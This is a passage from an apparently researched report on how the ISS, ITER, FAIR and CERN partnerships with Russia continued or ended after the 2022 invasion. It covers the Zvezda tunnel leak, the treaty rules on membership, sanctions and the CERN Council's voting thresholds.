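In August, Dana Weigel, NASA's station manager, said the agency hoped to extend its cross-flight agreement with Roscosmos and that such agreements usually ran for a year to a year and a half, according to Вести.ru's *NASA намерено продлить соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС*. In November, NASA confirmed that the agreement now ran to 2030, as Галкин reported in *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*. Until then, the two agencies had continued the arrangement during the war by renewing it for short periods.

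### The leak in the Russian tunnel

The hardest test of the relationship since 2022 has been a technical problem, an air leak in the short tunnel that connects Zvezda to a docking port for Progress ships. The tunnel, known by its Russian initials, PrK, has cracks in its walls and has leaked since 2019.

The leak rate was once as low as 0.2 pounds (0.1 kilograms) a day. It rose to 2.4 pounds in February 2024 and 3.7 pounds (1.7 kilograms) in April, according to *Top 'safety risk' for the ISS is a leak*, Space.com's article on the 2024 audit. NASA's station manager at the time, Joel Montalbano, said in February that the leak did not affect the crew's safety. But by August, NASA had rated the leak five out of five on its risk scale for both likelihood and impact.

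The agencies shared metal samples, welds and investigation reports. They narrowed the search to the tunnel's welds but did not find the root cause. They also disagreed about how serious the leak was. Roscosmos was confident that it could monitor the leak and close the hatch before the leak rate became untenable, but NASA OIG found that the agencies had never agreed on what rate was untenable.

NASA could not settle the matter itself, because Russia owns the tunnel and is responsible for maintaining it, so NASA could only protect its own side. The agencies agreed that Russia would keep the tunnel closed except when cosmonauts had to move cargo. Whenever it was open, the crew would shut a hatch between the Russian and American segments.

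NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they came back. On 5 June the agency ordered five of the seven people aboard into the docked Dragon and told them to prepare for a possible evacuation, while two cosmonauts got ready for major repairs. South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) links the order to a disagreement with Russia over how to repair the cracks. Roscosmos said the loss of pressure did not endanger the crew or the station's systems, according to Russia Herald's *NASA crew takes cover while Russian cosmonauts fix ISS leak*, which reprinted a story from the Russian state outlet RT.

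Roscosmos then dropped the major repair and applied more sealant, and the crew returned to normal work. Susan Helms, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's independent safety panel, praised the decision to shelter the crew. She called the leaks "one of the most significant safety risks of the program", according to *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*.

In early August the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that the module had stopped losing air and that NASA had confirmed the repair. But by November the partners had decided to keep the tunnel closed permanently. Zak reports that they did so because nobody could stop the leak.

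The closure made Russia's deliveries more complicated. Progress ships used to dock behind the tunnel, where the crew could unload them and their engines lined up with the station's main axis for raising its orbit. The ship Russia launched on 24 November 2026 was the first that had to use separate ports for unloading and raising the orbit. It was due to unload at another Russian module, then move to the old port and raise the orbit with the hatches shut. *Russia launches Progress cargo ship to the International Space Station* (Wall, 2026) also describes this "port-hopping".

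The agencies took about seven years to find a way to live with the leak, and they did so without fully agreeing on how dangerous it was. Their dependence on each other gave them a reason to keep talking, but it also left American astronauts exposed to a fault that NASA had no right to repair.

### Substitutes for Russian engines

NASA has been reducing its dependence on Russian propulsion. In June 2022 Cygnus, an American cargo ship, raised the station's orbit slightly in its first operational boost. A SpaceX cargo Dragon also raised the orbit in a November 2024 test, and in 2025 SpaceX flew another Dragon with extra engines and fuel for repeated boosts.

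These ships can slow the station's fall, so Rogozin's threat would be less serious today than it was in February 2022. But they have not replaced the Russian segment. NASA's inspector general still described the station's propulsion as dependent on Russia more than two years after the first Cygnus boost. The rearranged docking plan of November 2026 also suggests that Russian engines remain important, since the partners would be unlikely to move each Progress between ports if they could easily do without it.

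Bringing the station down also depends on both countries. The original plan was for three Russian Progress ships to steer it into an empty part of the Pacific. In June 2024 NASA gave SpaceX an $843 million contract, excluding launch, for a vehicle to make the final descent instead. Russian propulsion would still have to keep the station at the right height and orientation until then, and SpaceNews reported that the new plan assumed two Progress ships. The July 2026 agreement removed one obstacle, because Russia had previously committed only to 2028.

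The American vehicle could still be late. Its schedule allows five and a half years from contract to launch, but major NASA spaceflight programmes have taken about eight and a half on average. If Russia left before the vehicle was ready, NASA might have no safe way to bring the station down.

Neither country has a new station to move to. NASA wants to rent space on commercial stations, but a June 2026 report by Congress's audit office found that companies working at the usual pace of NASA projects would probably not have them ready until 2031. Russia has planned a national station for years but has not launched its first module.

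### No common programme on the Moon

The United States and Russia had begun planning their next big space projects separately before the war, which suggests that working together on one system had not built lasting trust. Russia once discussed supplying an airlock for Gateway, a station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, but in 2020 Rogozin dismissed the project as too American. In March 2021 Roscosmos signed a memorandum with China to build a lunar research base instead. Russia also stayed out of the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon.

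The invasion widened the split, and Russia has not since joined NASA's lunar programme. A joint lunar project would require new hardware, contracts and technology transfers, which sanctions and politics now make difficult, whereas the station's hardware was already in place.

The July 2026 meeting produced one new area of cooperation, which was closely tied to safety. Bakanov said NASA had asked for more detailed coordination to keep the two countries' satellites from colliding. A collision could damage either country's satellites, regardless of relations between their governments.

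### Preserved or postponed

The record fits the view that dependence keeps partners cooperating only until each has a substitute. Each time Russia extended its participation, it had no other station to use, and NASA has spent years developing replacements for what Russia provides. No planned successor station has both a Russian and an American half.

But the partnership survived the loss of one dependence. By 2022 NASA no longer needed the Soyuz to reach orbit and could have stopped flying on it. It chose to trade seats instead of buying them, because the two segments still needed each other's crews and a second spacecraft was a useful backup. Cooperation would probably become much more fragile only if several substitutes became available together, above all for propulsion and the station itself.

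The station is also an imperfect test of dependence, since both countries had plenty to gain from staying. By 2022 NASA had spent about $118 billion on it, and leaving would have left Russia with nowhere to send cosmonauts for long missions. These benefits alone might have kept the partners together for some time. They explain less well why NASA and Roscosmos kept coordinating every day in the first weeks of the war, when other institutions gave up valuable projects almost immediately. An institution could suspend a research grant while it decided what to do, but the station needed power and orbital control throughout.

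If current plans hold, the partnership will have lasted more than eight years from the start of the full-scale war, and it may go on longer. NASA officials believe the station could last through the late 2030s if necessary, according to GAO, the audit office, although the structural problems behind the cracks remain. A bill that a Senate committee approved in March 2026 would keep the station running until at least 2032 and until a commercial successor is ready. In October Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, according to Москва 24's *Россия обсуждает с партнерами продление работы МКС до 2032 года* (2026).

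## Treaty membership without a power to expel: ITER and FAIR

The ITER Agreement, like the space station's, has no clause for expelling a partner. But the reactor is still under construction, so a Russian departure would delay the project without putting anyone at risk. Officials usually cite the treaty when they explain why Russia is still a member.

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, away from the walls. At about 150 million degrees, hydrogen nuclei in the plasma can fuse and release energy. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) traces the project to talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Construction began in 2010.

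### The rules on membership

ITER's seven founding members are Euratom (the EU's nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and the EU published the text with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The treaty came into force on 24 October 2007, according to the University of Oslo's copy of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006).

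The ITER Agreement gives members no way to expel another member. Article 4 is a single sentence that makes every party to the treaty a member of the organisation, and no other article lets the rest end a party's membership or take away its vote.

ITER's council could not give itself the power to expel a member either. It may use powers not listed in the treaty if the organisation needs them for its purpose, but only by unanimous vote, so Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Adding an expulsion clause would take a unanimous recommendation from the council and then ratification by all seven parties, including Russia.

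The council must be unanimous on 12 of the 26 items on its list of powers, and on the design of the voting system. On everything else, members must first try to reach consensus, meaning that no member objects. If they fail, they vote, and each member's vote is weighted to reflect its contribution. Europe pays almost half the cost and the other six members share the rest equally, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. That gives Russia a share of about 9.1 per cent, so the others can probably outvote it on routine matters.

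| Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Appointing a director-general or extending the term | Unanimity |
| Setting the total budget or changing how members share the cost | Unanimity |
| Admitting a member or recommending an amendment | Unanimity |
| Using a power that the agreement does not list | Unanimity |
| Moving a component from one member to another | Consensus or a weighted vote, plus the consent of the members concerned |
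| Adopting the annual budget or appointing senior staff | Consensus or a weighted vote |
| Extending the agreement | Unanimity |
| Ending the agreement early | Agreement of all parties |

Russia can leave ITER. Since October 2017, ten years after the treaty came into force, any party except Euratom has been able to give notice of withdrawal. Notice given in 2026 would take effect at the end of the 2027 financial year. A departing member still owes its full contribution to building the reactor, so under the treaty's terms Russia would save little by withdrawing during construction. A member that leaves once the reactor is running also owes its share of the cost of dismantling it. Euratom, as host, has no right to withdraw, so the EU could not end this partnership with Russia by leaving ITER.

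The members also cannot rely on the treaty expiring soon, since it lasts 35 years, until October 2042. The last five years are set aside for shutting the reactor down. The council may extend the treaty by up to ten years in total, but it must decide at least six years before the end, by October 2036, and Russia will be able to veto any extension. The European Parliament has already listed the legal framework after 2042 among the project's uncertainties.

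The agreement gives members only limited means of settling disputes. They must first consult each other, and then either side can ask for mediation, normally by the council's chair. The mediator's meeting must begin within 30 days and end within another 60, after which the mediator writes a report with a recommendation. Arbitration takes place only if both sides agree to it. The other members therefore could not use the treaty to bring Russia before a tribunal without its consent, for example over an unpaid contribution, and Russia could not force them into arbitration if they restricted its part in the work.

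In March 2022 Jan Panek, the European Commission official responsible for ITER, told a European Parliament committee that no provision allowed the members to exclude a signatory. According to Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project 'not an easy subject'* (2022), Panek thought that the statutes technically allowed a lesser sanction but that the seven members would find it hard to agree on one. Two of those members, China and India, had not condemned the invasion, so even if the other six could have expelled Russia by unanimous vote, they might not have done so.

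### Contributions paid in hardware

An in-kind contribution is the share a member provides as equipment or staff instead of money. Each ITER member makes its contributions through its own domestic agency, which orders parts to ITER's specifications, mostly from that member's industry. Russia's agency, Project Center ITER, belongs to Rosatom, which counts 25 systems in Russia's contribution.

This arrangement protects Russia in addition to its membership, because the council cannot reassign a Russian component to another member without Russia's consent (see the table above). ITER (2026), Science|Business and ITER's *Recent milestones in Russia* describe the main Russian supplies, which include the following.

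| Russian supply | What it does |
|---|---|
| Poloidal field magnet 1 | Helps hold and shape the plasma |
| Niobium-tin superconductor | Carries current in the reactor's magnets |
| Eight gyrotrons | Heat the plasma with microwaves; a third of the planned capacity |
| Divertor dome | Forms part of the structure at the base of the chamber that removes heat and ash |
| First wall panels | Shield the vessel and magnets from heat and neutrons |
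| Switches, busbars and resistors | Supply power to the magnets and protect them |
| Port plug test stands | Test the plugs that will close the reactor's openings |

Some of this work needed new factories. Russia built a plant at a Rosatom site in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of the superconductor a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

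Replaceability is how quickly and cheaply the other partners could take over a departing partner's work. For ITER, Russia's replaceability varies by component. Russia supplies a third of the gyrotron capacity and other members supply the rest, and China shares the order for 225 of the first wall panels. Other countries can therefore make these parts, but a second supplier could not take over quickly.

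A new supplier of ITER's first wall panels would have to test small mock-ups, then partial prototypes and finally full-scale ones before it could start series production, as the current manufacturers had to. The panels that Russia and China are making have to withstand 4.7 megawatts of heat per square metre, more than twice the load on the 215 panels that Europe supplies. The Efremov Institute in St Petersburg had already put a full-scale prototype through its factory tests when ITER switched the panels' armour from beryllium to tungsten. The institute had to begin qualifying the design again, but with experience that a new supplier would lack.

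Late changes would also affect other members' work. ITER (2026) reported in June that a workshop in Qinshan, China, was receiving production parts for the divertor from several suppliers and preparing to assemble them. A missing dome could delay an assembly whose other parts were ready.

ITER depends less on Russia as a supplier with each delivery. Once the project has a finished magnet, it no longer needs the factory that made it, except perhaps for repairs. The other members depend on Russia most for parts it has not yet delivered, so a break would have harmed them more in 2022 than it would near the end of construction.

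### Deliveries under sanctions

The ITER Agreement does not override sanctions. Under Article 20, no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology if its own export controls forbid it. The EU could therefore have blocked much of its exchange with Russia without breaking the treaty, but it chose to leave a legal route open for that exchange.

The EU's sanctions regulation, as it stood in February 2025, allowed national authorities to license exports of dual-use and other restricted technology to Russia for civil nuclear cooperation, particularly research and development. The same provisions covered intergovernmental space programmes.

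The authority must first establish that both the use and the user are non-military. It must refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the user is military, and it can revoke a licence later. The regulation also restricts exports to Russia's energy sector, but its definition of that sector leaves out civil nuclear activities. In April 2026 the EU narrowed the neighbouring exception for cybersecurity, which is the only change to these exceptions listed in Mondaq's *EU adopts 20th package against Russia*.

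These rules govern exports to Russia, but most of Russia's hardware for ITER is shipped out of Russia. In March 2022 Panek told the committee that no EU sanctions applied to fusion technology, but that the EU could still change its policy on Russian companies working on Europe's share of the reactor. The European Parliament later called for strict enforcement of sanctions there, including limits on buying components. The treaty protects the parts Russia has promised to ITER, but it gives Russian companies no right to contracts for Europe's parts.

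Russian deliveries continued. *Recent milestones in Russia*, which appears to date from 2024, reports that up to 15 trailers of switching equipment, busbar parts and resistors were due to leave the Efremov Institute by the end of the year. Project Center ITER had also just shipped a 20-tonne steel frame for a test stand from a factory in Bryansk.

The war's effect on ITER's schedule is harder to establish. The EU's auditors suggested that Russia's part in the financing and construction would cause delays and raise costs. ITER disputed this, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. The best-documented delays have other causes. By March 2022 ITER was already unlikely to meet its target of switching on in December 2025, because of pandemic shortages and the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind. ITER later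 stopped assembling the vacuum vessel for nearly two years after finding defects in its sectors and thermal shields.

The war did raise ITER's costs. European Parliament records on Parltrack cite an estimate that inflation, caused first by the pandemic and then by the war, would add €144 million in 2008 prices to the expected costs of Europe's ITER agency. The estimate does not separate the two causes, and the war would have raised European prices even if Russia had left ITER.

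In-kind contributions also avoid some payment problems, because Russia can pay its own factories and send the finished part without moving money through a European bank. But Members of the European Parliament noted that Russia also owes ITER annual contributions. Any cash transfer could run into the kind of banking problem that held up the Kurchatov Institute's payment to the European XFEL.

### Closer contacts in 2026

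In May 2025 three centre-right members of the European Parliament asked what the Commission planned to do about Russia's membership of ITER. They noted that the Commission's plan to end dependence on Russian energy left out fusion. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, one of the three, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), called Russia's full membership deeply problematic but thought it impossible in practice to exclude one party without endangering the whole project.

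Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, replied in July 2025 that a member could leave only by its own choice. He added that Russia's influence was "minimised", according to Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*. His reason for Russia remaining a member was the treaty, while the reason in Teodorescu Måwe's question was worry about what would happen to the project without Russia.

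Contacts grew closer the following year. In St Petersburg on 4 June 2026, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute. ITER (2026) reported that the agreement provides for exchanges of scientific information, joint research, training and joint supervision of doctoral students. The institute built the world's first tokamak in 1954 and has helped develop many of Russia's ITER components. During the same visit, Barabaschi spoke at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum and received an honorary doctorate from the institute.

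On 15 July a delegation from the Kurchatov Institute visited ITER to discuss possible projects under the agreement. These included research on plasma disruptions and runaway electrons, and training people to operate tokamaks. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, arrived the next day with a delegation of 20 that included the director of JINR. Falkov described ITER as "a unique space of trust".

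The treaty explains only part of this. It requires the director-general to promote collaboration between ITER and its members' fusion programmes, but it does not require him to sign this agreement during a war. Barabaschi also had a practical reason to treat every member alike, because the council must be unanimous to appoint a director-general or extend the term.

Meanwhile, the EU was becoming more interested in fusion as an industry. Jørgensen, who wanted the EU to be the first to commercialise fusion, visited the site on 7 September and called it "a key strategic technology for Europe", according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. Two days later, Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described this ambition as a dilemma for the EU, which still relied on Russian expertise and technology in the project.

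On 2 December, Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, told a congress of young scientists in St Petersburg that "we agreed" Russia would take a number of management posts at Cadarache, where ITER is based, according to ПРАЙМ. He did not say which posts or who the other party to the agreement was.

ITER's rules give Russia some claim to such posts. The organisation is supposed to hire qualified staff, but it also has to consider how posts are distributed among members relative to their contributions. The director-general proposes senior staff and the council appoints them, by weighted vote if it cannot reach consensus, so the other members could probably reject a Russian candidate. No one appointed may take instructions from a government. If Russians do fill several senior posts, though, the Commission will find it harder to maintain that Russia's influence is minimal.

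### The charge that ITER is a sanctions loophole

In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) argues that ITER has become an exception to sanctions that benefits Russia. Lapenko works for DiXi Group, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation that studies energy. She says Russia gains knowledge of superconductors, magnets, cryogenics and engineering for extreme temperatures and radiation, some of which could have military uses. Some of the Russian institutes involved also work for the defence sector.

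DiXi Group adds that Russia could abuse ITER's privileges and immunities to get around sanctions. This concern has some basis in the treaty, which gives ITER and its property the immunities the organisation needs for its work in every member's territory. Despite these immunities, ITER must observe French laws in fields such as health, nuclear safety and radiation protection, but the treaty's list of these laws does not mention sanctions or export controls. DiXi Group wants audits of deliveries that involve sanctioned organisations, which would address this gap without expelling Russia.

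ITER's defenders can point to other parts of the treaty, which allow members to use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes and bar them from passing it to others for weapons. The treaty also requires ITER to publish its scientific results or make them widely available after a reasonable time, so Russia could learn much of the science even if it left. Exporters still need licences to send sensitive equipment from the EU to Russia.

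These safeguards work better for equipment than for knowledge, because customs officers can stop a crate, but it is much harder to check how an engineer uses experience gained from working on a magnet. The treaty also requires ITER to share information with all members on equal terms, so the others cannot quietly keep Russia out of technical exchanges. The treaty provides no inspections to check that members keep their promise of peaceful use. The risk is plausible, but Lapenko does not show how large it is or identify a weapon or military programme that has used ITER technology.

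According to Andersen, some critics in the EU argue instead that the EU should avoid depending on Russia for a technology that could become important, though they do not want to shut Russian scientists out of research in general. Supporters answer that the founders designed ITER so that science could continue through political change. A successful reactor would intensify this disagreement, because the knowledge would be worth more to everyone, including Russia.

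Lapenko also contends that the real obstacle is a lack of political will, since CERN cut its ties with Russian institutions. She acknowledges that CERN and ITER have different legal structures. That difference matters because Russia was never a member of CERN. Her argument is stronger if it concerns joint work with Russia instead of Russia's membership. Nothing in the treaty stops the EU from refusing export licences or ending its companies' purchases from Russia. FAIR went much further without ending Russia's membership.

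### FAIR: the same protection without the work

Russia signed the convention for FAIR, the accelerator centre in Darmstadt, on 4 October 2010. Before the invasion, Russian institutes were making components for its accelerators and experiments. FAIR says its contracts with Russian entities were cancelled under EU sanctions. It is now buying replacements, mainly in Europe, and says other suppliers can make every part it needs.

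FAIR nevertheless regards both the convention and its company agreement with Rosatom as valid. Independent lawyers found no legal grounds at present for excluding Russia, under either international law or company law. This is slightly weaker than ITER's position, since "at present" implies that the answer could change. So far, though, Russia has kept its membership in both projects.

Neither ITER nor FAIR can expel a member, yet Russian factories still make parts for ITER and no longer make them for FAIR. Something besides the lack of a power to expel must therefore explain why the work for ITER continued.

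One likely reason is that FAIR could turn to other manufacturers, mostly in Europe, whereas ITER would have to requalify suppliers for some of the most demanding parts of its reactor. FAIR's claim that it can do without Russia shows only that the company considered replacement feasible, not that it would be cheap or quick.

How each project obtains its parts also matters. FAIR's supply contracts could end while Russia remained a shareholder. At ITER, Russia's components are part of its contribution as a member, and the council cannot reassign them without Russia's consent. ITER's rules therefore protect some of Russia's work as well as its membership, but they cannot force Russia to deliver or another country to grant an export licence.

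Sanctions law also affected the two projects differently, at least in practice. ITER clearly fits the exception for civil nuclear research. FAIR studies atomic nuclei, but the regulation does not define civil nuclear cooperation, and it is unclear whether an accelerator centre would qualify. Even if it did, a German authority would have had to grant each licence when the country's main science organisations had frozen their work with Russia. Seven members govern ITER, and at least two of the largest did not share Europe's position on the war.

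Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The European XFEL adds a little more evidence, because Russia also kept its stake there while the joint work stopped.

When the invasion began, the laser was already built and running, so the company mainly needed Russia's money and could draw on its reserves instead. ITER's partners could also have found more money if Russia had stopped paying, but they could not have immediately bought a qualified replacement for every Russian component.

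## Expiry dates and voting thresholds: CERN, Russia and the Dubna institute

Russia was never a member of CERN, so CERN could end their cooperation more easily than ITER, whose treaty has no provision for removing a member. Russian scientists worked at CERN under a five-year agreement, which CERN chose to end when the term ran out in November 2024. CERN could have done the same with JINR, the intergovernmental institute in Dubna, but only 13 of CERN's 23 member states reportedly voted to, three fewer than required. JINR's agreement now runs until January 2030.

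### Observer status and tacit renewal

Soviet physicists began working with CERN in the 1950s, and the two sides signed their first agreement in 1967, according to T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* (2024). As an observer, Russia paid nothing into CERN's budget, but its scientists could work on the detectors of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main machine.

Russia's scientific work at CERN depended more on the International Cooperation Agreement that CERN and Russia concluded in December 2019 than on Russia's observer status. Protocols and memoranda under this agreement let Russian institutes take part in particular experiments.

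The agreement had a first term of five years. It would then renew automatically for another five (tacit renewal) unless CERN or Russia gave written notice at least six months before the renewal date. JINR's 2010 agreement with CERN has the same clause and had renewed twice before the war.

Under such a clause, the agreement continues if the council cannot decide. Anyone who wants to end it has to win a vote before the notice deadline. A grant programme, by contrast, usually stops at the end of its funding period unless someone decides to pay for more.

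### From suspension to notice

At an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, both "until further notice". The resolution (CERN, 2022) needed the votes of two-thirds of all member states, the same majority that the council's rules require for granting observer status. All 23 member states had voted at the United Nations a week earlier to condemn the invasion, so the majority was probably easy to reach.

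On 25 March the council went further and endorsed the management's decision to stop exchanging money, materials and staff with Russian institutes. It also suspended joint events and membership of each other's scientific committees, and stopped giving people from those institutes new contracts of association, which outside scientists need to work at CERN. Those who already had a contract could stay.

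The council placed similar limits on JINR that day and suspended its observer status too. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the council, recalls in ZN.UA's *False Neutrality Of Russian Science* that he had suggested including JINR.

The council first treated Russia and JINR differently on 16 June 2022. It declared that it intended to end Russia's agreement at expiry, though it could reconsider if the situation in Ukraine changed. This declaration again required the votes of two-thirds of all member states, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). In a parallel resolution on JINR, CERN undertook only to review the agreement well before the deadline for notice. This resolution required a simple majority of the member states present and voting.

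Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, often officials from its science ministry, but an ambassador in Geneva told The Geneva Observer (*The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia*, 2024) that the real discussions about Russia happened between governments and ministries. John Ellis, a physicist who worked at CERN for 38 years, thought the British position came from the very top of the government and went against what most scientists would have wanted.

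The council postponed its decision from 6 October to 15 December 2023. That left only 12 days to give notice to Belarus, whose similar agreement expired on 27 June 2024, and more than five months to give notice to Russia. The council ended both agreements at the December session, along with every related protocol and memorandum, according to CERN's *Two-hundred-and-fourteenth session of the Council* (2023).

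CERN's cooperation with Belarusian institutes stopped in June and with Russian ones on 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) announced that scientists of either nationality could continue if they belonged to an institute elsewhere. The Geneva Observer found only one earlier case of CERN sanctioning a country, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1992 following a UN Security Council resolution. The Council passed no such resolution against Russia, which can veto one.

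### Sixteen votes out of 23

CERN does not publish how its members vote, so the counts come from journalists. The Geneva Observer, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the process, reported that the December 2023 vote was a secret ballot. By its count, 17 member states voted to end the agreement with Russia and six abstained: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. France, which hosts CERN with Switzerland, voted with the majority.

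The council voted on JINR at its session of 20–21 June 2024, about five weeks before the deadline for notice. Thirteen of the 23 members voted to end the agreement, short of the required two-thirds, according to a T-invariant report published in English as Meduza's *Concerning CERN*. According to CERN's *Two-hundred-and-seventeenth session of the Council* (2024), the council "decided not to terminate" the agreement, which could be misread as meaning that most members wanted JINR to stay.

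The Swiss broadcaster SRF also found that the vote fell short of a two-thirds majority. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed ending the agreement, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*.

| Date | Proposal | Majority required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Suspend Russia's observer status and rule out new collaborations | Two-thirds of all members | Adopted |
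| 16 June 2022 | Declare an intention to end Russia's agreement | Two-thirds of all members | Adopted |
| 16 June 2022 | Review JINR's agreement before the notice deadline | Simple majority of members voting | Adopted |
| 15 December 2023 | End Russia's agreement | Two-thirds (reported) | Adopted |
| June 2024 | End JINR's agreement | Two-thirds (reported) | Failed |

The CERN Council's documents confirm the two-thirds rule for declaring an intention to end Russia's agreement. For the two votes on ending an agreement, the rule comes from press reports, because CERN's summaries of those sessions give neither the threshold nor the count. The reported numbers are consistent with a threshold of two-thirds of all member states, because 13 votes to Hungary's one would have ended JINR's agreement if only votes for and against had counted.

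Two-thirds of 23 is 15.3, so a proposal needs 16 votes. Eight members are therefore enough to form a blocking minority, whether they vote against the proposal or abstain. Abstaining lets a government help keep an agreement in force without publicly defending it.

The decision to end Russia's agreement passed with one more vote than it needed. If two more states had abstained, the agreement would have renewed automatically until late 2029, although the restrictions of March 2022 would have stayed in place. Ten states withheld their support from the JINR proposal, two more than were needed to block it.

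T-invariant's sources also said that an attempt to end JINR's agreement in March 2024 failed because Germany abstained. If Germany's vote alone would have been enough, 15 states must have been in favour, and two of them had changed position by June.

The outcome depended as much on the voting rule as on the members' opinions. The table below shows what the reported vote on JINR would have led to under other rules, assuming that the 13 states that wanted to end the agreement would also have refused to renew it.

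| Rule | What it requires | Result for JINR |
|---|---|---|
| Renews unless two-thirds of all members vote to end it (the actual rule) | 16 votes to end; 13 reported | Continues |
| Renews unless a majority of all members vote to end it | 12 votes to end; 13 reported | Ends |
| Renews unless two-thirds of the votes cast are for ending it | 13 votes are enough if no more than six members vote against | Ends, if only Hungary opposed |
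| Lapses unless two-thirds of all members vote to renew it | 16 votes to renew; at most 10 available | Ends |

JINR's agreement survived because it renewed automatically unless states voted to end it, and the threshold for ending it was too high for a majority of 13 to meet. Under the last rule in the table, eight hostile or undecided states could end any agreement that came up for renewal.

Some states supported ending Russia's agreement but not JINR's, and the rules don't explain why. JINR is formally an international organisation with its own member states, and CERN has long treated it separately from Russia. CERN made JINR an observer in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea.

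Several CERN members also had their own ties to Dubna. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, lists Bulgaria and Romania as members of JINR, Slovakia as a suspended member, and Germany, Hungary, Italy and Serbia as associates. All seven belong to CERN, and together they are one short of a blocking minority. The ballot was secret, so any claim that these ties affected their votes is a guess.

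### What CERN lost

Scientists from Russian and Belarusian institutes began leaving long before the agreements ended. Their number fell from about 1,000 at the start of the war to 850 in August 2023 and 500 that December, according to The Geneva Observer. Some had joined institutes in other countries, which CERN allowed.

Before the vote, CERN's management gave the council a confidential fact sheet that described 55 of these scientists as "mission critical" for running the LHC. It also mentioned about 100 potential "security problems", but The Geneva Observer could not establish what that meant.

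The long notice period helped both the affected scientists and the experiments. CERN had announced its intention almost two and a half years before the agreement ended and gave formal notice nearly a year ahead. MIT, by contrast, left Skoltech the day after the invasion. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, told Physics Today that the laboratory had identified a few dozen scientists who could not or did not want to return to Russia, some because they had signed statements against their government. CERN gave priority to helping these scientists and those essential to the accelerator or the experiments.

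About 90 scientists found affiliations in Europe or the United States and could keep working with CERN. Fewer than 500 others still belonged to Russian institutes in 2024 and had to stop, CERN spokesman Arnaud Marsollier said, according to Dawn. Most scientists who take part in CERN's work do so from their home institutes, so many of those who had to stop lost access to data and experiments but did not have to move.

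Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. They kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses, and Mnich said CERN might extend this. Students who had not yet started were worse off, because CERN had admitted nobody new from Russian institutes since 2022. One Russian scientist told T-invariant that colleagues had tried for years, without success, to get younger people admitted. Established physicists could look for jobs in Europe, but the scientist saw no future in Russia for young people in the most advanced experiments.

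CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's contributions, which Mnich put at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for maintaining and running the experiments. Russia had promised another 50 million francs' worth of equipment, over several years, for upgrades to the collider and its detectors.

The heads of the four largest LHC experiments expected the break to affect preparations for the upgrade, according to Research Professional News' *Preparation of Large Hadron Collider upgrade will be affected, say experiment heads*. The upgrade fell further behind, but Mnich (2024), in *Report from CERN*, attributed the delays to technical problems with parts such as sensors and chips. By late 2024 he believed the experiments had passed on the departing scientists' know-how in most cases, with possible exceptions "where science will suffer".

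CERN could manage without Russia partly because Russia had already delivered so much. The CMS detector contains brass from more than a million Soviet navy shell casings. Russia supplied the parts in 2002 and 2003, and they stayed in place when the agreement ended. In 2022 CERN still needed Russia mostly for expertise, which other institutes could acquire given enough time.

### Names without institutes

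Joint papers caused a dispute long before the agreement ended. A paper from a large LHC experiment lists all the collaboration's members, often thousands of people, and their institutes. After the invasion, Ukrainian physicists did not want their names to appear beside those of Russian institutes that had endorsed the war. Researchers estimated that the dispute had held up dozens of papers from the ATLAS experiment, according to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*.

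Grynyov told the head of one collaboration in March 2022 that Ukraine would not vote for its proposal. By his account, at the end of that summer CERN and the experiments told Ukrainians they could either sign papers alongside the Russian institutes or stop signing papers. After younger Ukrainian scientists protested publicly, the collaborations agreed at the last moment to consider a Ukrainian proposal as well. It won the vote in all of them in early 2023.

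Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023) reproduce the wording that the four large LHC collaborations adopted for listing authors. Authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes, and from JINR, sign with their names and their ORCID identifiers, which are unique to each researcher. Their affiliation appears only as an institute "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". The journal receives the full list of institutes but does not publish it.

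This denied public credit to the institutes but not their scientists. The experiment in Japan went further and removed every author's institute, so no country stood out. The LHC's solution made it obvious which authors were from Russia or its partners, but it let publication resume while the agreement was still in force. Scientists who returned to Russian institutes after November 2024 remained on the author lists for another year, as anyone who leaves a CERN collaboration does.

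### What JINR kept

JINR's agreement with CERN continues, but the restrictions of March 2022 still apply. According to Mnich, JINR and its staff can remain members of experiments that are already running. They cannot start new projects or hold joint events with CERN, and neither institute has observer status at the other or a seat on its scientific committees. CERN also admits no one new from JINR, so the group shrinks each time a JINR scientist retires or leaves.

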